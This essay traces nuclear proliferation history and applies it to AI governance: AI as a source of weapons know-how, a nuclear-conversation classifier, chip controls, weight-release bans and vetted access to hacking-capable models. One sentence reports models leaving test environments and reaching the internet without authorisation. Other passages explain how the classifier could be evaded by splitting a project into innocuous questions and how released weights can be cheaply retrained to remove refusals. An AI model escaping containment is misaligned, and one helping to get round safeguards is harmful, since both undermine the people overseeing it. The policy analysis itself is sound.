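The most damaging known theft of nuclear knowledge since Fuchs was of information about how to make fissile material. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He copied centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers, took them to Pakistan in 1975, and led the programme that produced the country's enriched uranium. Urenco still had its drawings, but its owners could not recover the copies.

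Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of middlemen. Libya, the most ambitious customer, had never built an enrichment plant, and the network offered to supply a complete one. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges with around a hundred components each, or about a million parts in all. Some parts had to withstand very high stresses at high speed, and few workshops could make them. The network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai.

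American and British intelligence agencies tracked this trade, and in October 2003 they had the ship *BBC China* diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where searchers found crates of centrifuge components bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over its equipment. The components had to cross borders in containers, with invoices, but nobody could have intercepted the drawings in this way, since a courier can carry them in a briefcase and a computer can send them in seconds.

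But the interception came almost thirty years after Khan had copied the drawings. By then Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons and Iran was building its own plant. Investigators could find physical parts, but they had to look for them and be willing to act on what they found. They could not recover some of the network's documents. They later discovered electronic weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and could not establish who else had copies.

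Libya might not have succeeded even if the ship had arrived. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated what Khan was selling. He makes a similar point about Pakistan, which reportedly received a bomb blueprint from China in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. This help seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb.

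### Skill that nobody has written down

Dennis is drawing on an argument about what it takes to build a bomb, made by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They separate explicit knowledge, which a person can write down and send to someone else, from tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but nobody learns from a list of instructions.

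If building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, then leaked documents are less dangerous than they look. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could also, in a sense, be uninvented. Tacit knowledge exists only in people, so if the world's weapons designers retired without training successors, the skill would be lost. A later government would have to go through something like the original invention again, even if it had the old documents.

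The first bomb makers badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that "three experienced men" and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory had room for 18 senior scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Within three years, it had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, which the physicists had expected to be simple.

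Countries that tried to copy the bomb also found it difficult. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995), a newspaper version of the argument, uses the Soviet Union as its main example. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the bomb, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain took longer still, although it had sent scientists to Los Alamos. But neither country could test a bomb until it had built reactors and produced enough plutonium, which would have taken years even if the designers had known everything. The delays are therefore weak evidence about design skill.

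Livermore is a better example. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos and plenty of fissile material, but their first two tests failed. One didn't knock down the tower that held the device. A lack of material or documents can't explain these failures. Dennis, who describes the tests, adds that the designs were very unlike the Los Alamos ones, so ambition may have been partly responsible.

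Experienced designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best computer programs left out important physics and that a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield was "pretty good". According to Dennis, a laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers at the height of the Cold War.

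The Nth Country Experiment is weaker evidence against this than it first appears. Dobson and Selden had no experience, met no designers, and produced a credible bomb design in much less than ten years. However, they were allowed to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed most of the work that had made Los Alamos so large. Their bomb also only had to fit in an aeroplane or truck, whereas Cold War designers had to make weapons small and efficient enough for a missile.

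MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people who take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. This is a large concession if the worry is a terrorist group, which would be content with a crude device. Their argument is more persuasive about states that want a reliable arsenal, but even there Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. The experiment probably shows that MacKenzie and Spinardi overstate how much design depends on tacit knowledge. A good physicist can get further with books than the history of Los Alamos suggests, but the experiment did not test building the weapon.

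### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Several recent writers argue that AI could remove the obstacle that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that a language model trained on scientific papers and technical manuals could walk less experienced people through the steps of making a weapon. In the worst case, they write, leading models might rival entire design teams within a few years. They also point out that companies could build such a model without intending to, because they want models that are good at mathematics, programming and science, and those abilities will also be of some use to a weapons designer.

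Allison and Herzog acknowledge a contrary view from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have with complicated equipment. They reply that AI is different because so many people already use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations.

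Allison and Herzog also simulate a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and those that help others detect it. The simulation can't settle whether AI conveys tacit knowledge, because its rates of technological improvement are assumptions. They describe it as a way to structure the analysis, not to predict the future.

Some tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because the people who know it are not allowed to. An AI model might reconstruct some of this from related published work. It could also provide the kind of feedback a knowledgeable colleague would. Frank thought that the Nth Country physicists had lacked "the vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their work to a larger group. A chatbot that could find errors in a calculation would supply some of this feedback at any hour, and the claim about AI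 seems most plausible for this kind of help.

A written answer can tell a machinist what to try next, but the machinist still has to practise, and practising with plutonium is expensive and dangerous. Machines can replace some of this manual skill. According to Dennis, a standard method for copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone could buy. Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing and computer-controlled tools to similarly reduce the skill needed to build weapons. If they are right, a leaked design will become easier to use, but largely because of equipment, which governments can put on an export control list.

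None of this would provide fissile material. AI help with design would therefore be most useful to a state or group that already had some, because it could shorten the time between obtaining the material and having a bomb. People can assemble a weapon unnoticed in a small laboratory. AI help with enrichment would be more serious, though someone would still have to make and install the centrifuges. Allison and Herzog think models may eventually provide this help.

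### A filter for nuclear questions

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, has had to decide what a chatbot may say about nuclear weapons. OpenAI had already identified the compilation problem as a risk when it tested GPT-4 in 2023. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that a key danger was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and save the user research time. A chatbot can do in minutes what took Morland months of interviews, and can repeat the work for other users.

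In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with the NNSA to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

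Secrecy complicated the work. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment, but they could not give the company the classified facts it was supposed to protect. Instead, they gave it a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones from the NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier, and had the NNSA check the results.

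In this test, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, so its only errors were the worrying prompts it missed. These made up 3.8 per cent of all the prompts and 5.2 per cent of the worrying ones, which means roughly 73 per cent of the test set was worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts. If it was close to 300, the classifier missed 11 or 12 worrying prompts and correctly passed about 80 harmless ones.

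Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that the classifier will raise no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would have about one chance in eleven of flagging none of the 80. Nearly all real users are also harmless, unlike those in the test set. If 10 in every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were worrying, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would catch nine or ten of the worrying ones, mixed in with about a thousand false alarms.

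The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of its real traffic, flagging people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately worrying questions and didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well with real users, but gives no error rates for them.

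The second system addresses only part of the compilation problem. Looking at several conversations together showed that one that seemed dangerous was innocent. But as Anthropic describes it, the system reviews conversations that the classifier has already flagged. Someone who split a weapons project into questions that each looked like physics homework might never be flagged for review. A careless user who asks twenty openly worrying questions is more likely to be caught, because the classifier would have to miss all of them.

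Pan and Cheng point out that a company's classifier, however accurate, cannot screen questions that people ask an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Whether a model's answer can be restricted data

The born-secret rule covers information regardless of who produces it, and Zhang and Henderson argue that it could cover information produced by an AI model. If a chatbot gave instructions for a nuclear weapon, its developer might be communicating restricted data, even if the model had assembled the instructions entirely from public sources. They think there is a "high chance" that a court would find a violation. They also think the government could subpoena a developer to evaluate what its model produces.

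They treat gated access and open weights differently. If a developer can filter what the model tells people, perhaps only the dangerous answers are restricted data. If the weights are public and anyone can extract the information from them, the weights themselves might be born secret, and publishing them would be the offence. The developer could not take them back, and as the Hansen letter showed, a court order is useful only while few people have the information.

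"High chance" is too confident for a rule that courts have rarely tested. The *Progressive* order was a temporary ruling by one judge, and it binds no other court. A prosecutor would also have to show that the developer intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe that harm would follow. Zhang and Henderson suggest that reason to believe may be easy to show, because Judge Warren largely assumed it once he was satisfied that the article could do damage. They add that companies such as Anthropic have publicly warned that their models may pose nuclear risks, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings. That would be perverse, because a company that never tested its models would face less legal risk than one that did.

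Developers also can't easily tell whether they are complying. The list of what is restricted is partly secret, so a company without cleared staff can't check a model's answer against it. Large companies can settle these questions privately with the NNSA, but Zhang and Henderson want a clear procedure for smaller ones, with published thresholds and government evaluations before release. State legislatures may not be able to create this procedure, because the federal Act may override state rules about nuclear information.

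They end by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach. They write that if an ordinary person with a chatbot can reconstruct what Morland and Phillips pieced together by hand, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps. For a nuclear weapon, those steps include obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium.

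## The proposal to apply nonproliferation to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the fullest plan for AI nonproliferation, starts from the claim that AI, like the bomb, depends on something physical that governments can control, in this case advanced chips. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, when they published the plan in March 2025.

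*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that attempts it. Such a threat only works on someone with something to lose, and the paper considers terrorist groups and small pariah states ("rogue actors") too unpredictable to deter. For them it proposes nonproliferation, which limits what they can do, whatever they intend.

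### Chips, weights and answers

Hendrycks and colleagues divide nonproliferation into compute security, information security and AI security, which correspond roughly to chips, model weights and access to a running model. They claim that each has a precedent in weapons control.

Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them away from rogue actors. The goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The precedents are the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among countries that control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, would monitor the chips between visits.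 Officials would also verify the disposal of worn-out chips so that nobody could secretly resell them.

In one respect, chips could be easier to control than uranium. A chip can estimate its own location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Hendrycks and colleagues propose updating the chips' built-in software so that a chip switches itself off in the wrong country, or so that every chip periodically needs a new electronic permit. They expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

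Information security covers model weights and the research ideas behind them. The precedent is the secrecy around nuclear designs and bioweapon recipes and the vetting of people who handle them. Many of the measures are ordinary good practice, such as giving staff access to the weights only if their work requires it. A more unusual measure is for a company to announce that it has hidden a backdoor in its weights, whether or not it has, so that a thief would be afraid to use them.

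This part of the plan also includes an international ban on publishing the weights of models above certain capability levels. Their example is a model as capable as an expert virologist, which could help people engineer pathogens. They consider releasing such weights publicly to be potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because a release gives the weights to everyone, including the terrorists most likely to use them.

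AI security consists mostly of model safeguards. These have industrial precedents, such as chemical plants that automatically neutralise a hazardous substance when someone extracts it without authorisation, and companies that screen customers who order synthetic DNA. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test model safeguards before release, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. They prefer legal liability to licensing because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

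The proposal would also have developers check who their customers are. A virologist who studies pathogens could get access to capabilities that developers withhold from new anonymous accounts. Anyone caught trying to get around a model's safeguards would lose access and would have to pass the identity check again before making another attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare these measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice covers. The comparison works for someone using gated access. If refusals, filters and account checks each stopped nine attempts in ten, and failed independently of one another, only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. But a person who downloads published weights bypasses all three and needs only enough chips to run the model. Overall protection is therefore about as good as the protection on the easiest route, so the plan depends heavily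 on the ban on releasing weights.

The precedent for that ban is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues draw it from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agency to inspect or enforce compliance, and which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale after signing it. In their own comparison of policies, they list the convention as an example of low control and recommend something closer to the IAEA. They also credit the NPT with keeping fissile material from terrorists, but the treaty is about which states have nuclear weapons. The main obstacle for terrorists has been physical security, such as vaults and guards.

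### Two concessions

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think AI companies can protect their weights from the most capable states. Closing off every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort. They write that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that plenty of other employees would have trouble passing a security check. Dismissing all of them would send their skills abroad. They therefore aim for security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to publish the weights for ideological reasons.

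This is a reasonable place to stop if rival superpowers also keep the weights they steal away from everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to, for the same reason that the United States wanted Russia to keep track of its fissile material. But a state could publish stolen weights and still use them, whereas it would have to keep stolen plutonium to benefit from it. It might publish the weights to hurt the company that spent billions on training. Self-interest would probably stop a government from publishing a model that could design pathogens, but would be less of a restraint if the model were only good at hacking foreign targets.

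They also concede that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use". The plan is easier to defend because it aims only to give governments time to prepare, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to attack and stockpiling protective equipment.

### Chips to build a model and chips to run one

The case for controlling chips depends on the close link between a model's abilities and the computing power used to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between training computation and scores on standard tests. They compare this to how the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and conclude that restricting chips substantially limits what rogue actors can do.

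That conclusion follows only if rogue actors have to train their own models. A common data-centre chip of recent years has 80 GB of memory and performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

*chips needed = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000*

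Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), stored at 4 bits each, occupies 500 GB. Eight 80 GB chips provide 640 GB, enough for the weights and some working memory. Training the model a little further, for instance to remove its refusals, takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of new text. Ten million tokens, or about 75 books, would therefore take 6 × 10^19 operations.

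| Task | Chips | Time | Cost of the chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | about 145,000 | 100 days | about $4.3 billion |
| Train a released model further on 10 million tokens | about 16, to allow for extra memory | under 3 hours | about $480,000 |
| Run a released model | 8 | as long as the user likes | about $240,000 |

Chip controls therefore do much more to limit who can build a frontier model than who can run one that someone else has released. Training the model takes about 18,000 times as many chips as running it. The eight chips needed to run it draw about as much power as two electric kettles, while the training chips draw around 100 megawatts, excluding cooling, so the data centre would be hard to hide from satellites.

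Eight chips are enough for a small group. The chips have to read the model's full 500 GB to produce each token, and eight recent chips can together read around 27,000 GB a second. One user could therefore get up to about 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. A person who wants advice on growing one pathogen needs only one copy of the model, though more chips would help someone who wanted to run thousands of copies at once, perhaps to attack many computer networks.

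The same numbers affect how strict chip inspections would have to be. At a plutonium plant the size of UP3, losing track of 1 per cent of a year's output means losing track of ten significant quantities. If the world's factories shipped 5 million advanced chips in a year and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent, the missing 50,000 would be about a third of what the training run needs, and a secret project would also have to gather them in one place. Inspectors could therefore lose track of 1 per cent of chips and still prevent a secret frontier project. But 50,000 chips would make more than 6,000 eight-chip machines, so inspections with that loss rate could do almost nothing to stop a terrorist group from running a released model.

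Any fixed size of training run also becomes outdated as a threshold for dangerous models, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a project that takes 145,000 chips today would take about 5,400 after three years. For fissile material, the equivalent dispute is whether the significant quantity of plutonium should be 8 kg or 4 kg.

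Chip controls seem to stop few rogue actors. A terrorist group was never going to spend $4 billion on a data centre, though the controls might stop a small state such as North Korea, which could perhaps raise the money. Their main value is probably in supporting a ban on releasing dangerous weights. A single release is enough to defeat such a ban, so it has to hold in every country where someone can train a dangerous model. If chip controls keep the number of these countries small, fewer governments have to agree to the ban.

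### Export rules and smuggling

American chip controls have mainly targeted China, not rogue actors. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, responded with slower versions that fell just within the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided the world's countries into three groups and capped chip sales to the middle group. This was the closest any government had come to a worldwide licensing system for chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China if the US government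 received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a policy of considering such sales case by case.

No government sells enriched uranium on the terms of this policy, which lets China buy older chips while the United States takes a quarter of the price. A supplier that wanted to keep a country from having plutonium would not sell it any. The policy makes more sense as an attempt to stay ahead of a competitor while earning money from it. That is a legitimate purpose for an export control, but it differs from nonproliferation and may even conflict with it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its chips like fissile material, China will do the same with its own, but China has less reason to join a system of controls when it is the main target.

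Smugglers have also moved large numbers of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is close to the number in the training example above, though the smuggled chips went to many buyers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of what the training run needs but enough for more than 600 machines that could run a large released model.

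### The critics' case

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against comparing chips to fissile material. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They argue that AI has no input of this kind. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers get around export controls, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own chips, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

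Much of this is true of uranium as well. Horowitz and Kahn say that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but natural uranium is fairly common. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both scarce because the plants that make them are hard to build. Pakistan built its enrichment plant with stolen designs, and other countries followed, so the nuclear cartel also failed to contain its technology. But that spread took decades, and each new country still had to make its own material, while a chip design or a training method can improve within months. Supporters of chip controls can also point to an estimate in Foreign Affairs that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent. For now, a handful of governments have jurisdiction over almost anyone who could train a frontier model.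 The objection is therefore overstated for building models, but correct for running those already released.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI is general-purpose. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is weapons, whereas AI has uses in nearly every sector. They accept that AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, but say that having more physicists might too, and governments don't regulate physics degrees as they do weapons.

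Governments do regulate scientific expertise a little. Britain, for example, requires many foreign students to get security clearance before studying certain sensitive subjects. A physicist also takes years to train, can refuse to help, and can work on only one project at a time. The argument against broad controls is still a good one, because restricting a technology to stop a few people does more harm the more useful it is to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer it, because most of their measures for running models are narrow. A model can refuse to help enhance a virus and still write spreadsheets. Their chip controls are broad, because virologists and spreadsheet users rely on the same chips as everyone else.

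Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, while AI becomes more useful gradually. If last year's model is nearly as good as this year's, a country gains less by denying others the newest one. They acknowledge that superintelligence, if built, might give its creator a lasting advantage.

This is probably right about AI and national power, but it is less convincing about terrorism, where a task can have a threshold even if the technology does not. A model that gives correct advice on nine steps out of ten may be useless to an amateur who can't work out the tenth, and the next model may be good enough. Gradual improvement also gives delays some value. If defenders always have models a year better than those available to attackers, they can find weaknesses first, though this helps only if they fix them.

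Klyman and Piliero (2024) make a different objection in *AI and the A-bomb*. They argue that nothing separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, whereas nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military uses. A country can generate electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this. But an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes marketing emails could also write disinformation.

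Hendrycks and colleagues overstate how clearly peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology can be separated. They say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but France separates plutonium for use in power stations, and Japan has built a plant to do the same. Enriching uranium to reactor grade also takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. But an inspector can measure a sample's enrichment and compare it with the limit, and nobody can measure the harmfulness of chemistry advice in the same way. The best reply from Hendrycks and colleagues is to look at the person instead of the question. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might type identical requests, and a customer check gives the developer some basis for answering one and refusing the other. Such checks only work if the developer controls access to the model.

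Klyman and Piliero agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that computing power can limit who builds the most advanced models, and that training one requires finite physical inputs, as a nuclear explosion does. But they argue that once a developer openly releases a model, very little can prevent its spread, and people can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. In 2024 they noted that many models one generation behind the best were already free to download.

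Critics also point to private companies' control over AI. Of the notable machine-learning models built in 2023, Klyman and Piliero count 51 from companies and two from governments. The September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in Russian argues that governments designed and built nuclear weapons and still hold them tightly, whereas AI companies have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate. Private ownership is an obstacle, but governments have for decades regulated private companies that handle uranium. Private ownership might even make some controls easier, because a government can fine or shut down a company on its own territory but has to negotiate with, threaten or attack another government.

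The essay notes that American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan combined alliance guarantees and access to markets with a threat to withdraw military support if they refused. Countries that renounced the bomb could also share in peaceful nuclear technology. The essay argues that anyone who wants countries to accept limits on AI will have to offer something comparable. Digi24, which summarises the essay, describes one proposal from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for an agreement modelled on the NPT. Under it, only countries with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips, so a country would have to regulate its AI industry in order to have one.

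According to the essay, AI has also lacked an event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Several companies have recently reported that their models left test environments and got onto the internet without authorisation. The essay predicts that these incidents won't produce lasting pressure, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage. This prediction may be too pessimistic, because the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce the NPT, which opened for signature 23 years later, and the Indian test that prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group killed nobody.

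### What the critics would do instead

Horowitz and Kahn would regulate AI through the institutions that already govern its uses. Their examples are the US Food and Drug Administration and the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications, all of which manage technologies that many countries and companies already have. A regulator of medical devices, for example, would set standards for the AI used in them. These standards would make ordinary AI products more trustworthy but would do little to stop terrorists, because they would not seek approval.

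Klyman and Piliero want rules for how governments behave. One model is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep their warships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other. Because it restricted conduct rather than the ships themselves, it did not become obsolete when the ships changed. Another is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes a country responsible for what its companies do in space. If governments had to answer for harm caused by their AI companies, they would have a reason to supervise those companies. Klyman and Piliero would also require companies to assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before release, as laboratories do for dangerous experiments on pathogens.

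They also suggest sharing model safeguards with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These electronic locks prevent anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. Each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. Similarly, an AI company could benefit from a competitor's better filters, though the competitor could still publish its weights without them.

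Norms have a mixed record even between governments. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Norms also don't restrain people who don't care about their reputation. These critics propose standards and norms mostly for states and companies, while Hendrycks and colleagues are worried about terrorists, so the two sides are partly addressing different problems.

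Others would begin with domestic governance. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Gibbons wants oversight that binds every leading company, because she doesn't think corporate goodwill is a sound basis for policy. Neither proposal depends on AI resembling uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want mandatory testing and liability, would probably accept much of both.

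The alternative that deals most directly with terrorism is resilience, making society better able to withstand an attack, whatever tools the attacker used. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They think limits on who can have powerful models would be hard to enforce, since the knowledge of how to build them is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think such limits would concentrate AI in a few companies, creating single points of failure. If everyone depends on a few restricted models and one leaks, people may have built few other defences.

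They explain why defences should be further downstream using the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into revealing a password. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether it came from a criminal or a salesman. The email service has more information, such as how many people received the message and where its links lead. It can also block a phishing email regardless of whether a person, a gated model or a downloaded one wrote it.

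Phishing is a favourable example, however, because a bank can survive a thousand phishing emails and improve its filters after each one, whereas a society can't learn from repeated pandemics in this way. Biological defences also take time, and governments have to fund vaccine research, buy masks and improve ventilation before an attack. They are not good at paying for protection against something that hasn't happened. Resilience is the better long-term aim, but anyone who proposes it still has to say what will happen while it is being built.

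### How much time, and at what cost

Neither side expects to keep an AI capability restricted forever, which is what governments more or less hope to do with plutonium, so the two are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. Horowitz and Kahn write that export controls give a country "a window of time before competitors catch up", and that the question is what to do with it. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the time to prepare for malicious use.

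Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with their critics about how long controls would delay the spread of dangerous AI models. They emphasise that training depends on large numbers of chips, which suggests that few people could build a dangerous model for years. Their critics emphasise smuggling, better algorithms and open-weight models, which suggest a much shorter delay. Neither side gives a figure, but later evidence on how quickly open-weight models have caught up with restricted ones provides one way to test their views.

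The other disagreement is about how much of a burden the controls would be. Tracking every advanced chip would take a large inspectorate and the cooperation of many countries. A ban on releasing some weights would take capable models away from researchers and small companies that can't afford to train their own, even though few of them have any interest in pathogens. Horowitz and Kahn also object that designing an "IAEA for AI" takes officials' time away from ordinary standards.

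Whether a delay justifies its drawbacks depends on what the defenders need to do. Six months could be valuable to a company that has to fix a few hundred known software flaws. The same delay is worth much less to a government that needs five years to build vaccine factories, and almost nothing to one that has not decided to build them.

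## Restricting hacking-capable models to vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give software companies a delay of this kind. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). Anthropic kept the model off general sale. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

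Anthropic says the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the most important flaws fixed by then.

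### From a guest list to an application form

At first Anthropic chose the partners itself. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that by June other organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. That month, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

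OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Days earlier, it had delayed its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, and in November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability "Critical", a level above its previous cyber model's rating.

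In October, Anthropic replaced its list of partners with three tiers, which it describes in *Cyber Verification Program*. The table compares these with Daybreak's two tiers, using the description OpenAI gives applicants.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; decision usually due in two days |
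| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits and breaking into systems with the owner's permission | Evidence of past work, background checks, controlled devices and networks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | As above, plus an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Identity check; fewer refusals on some general models |
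| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and research | Access to special cyber models; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Anthropic first gave access to about 50 chosen organisations. Six months later, an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a photo ID can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.1, though they would face more filters than a professional testing team. Governments don't relax the rules on plutonium within six months of first producing it. Anthropic could relax its restriction because it always meant it to last only until it had better model safeguards. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, but it presumably now judges that its own are.

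### One request through the layers

Suppose a bank's security team asks GPT-6 Cyber to write an exploit for a known flaw in the bank's payment server, to test whether an attacker could use the flaw and whether the repair works. A thief could use the same exploit to break into the server.

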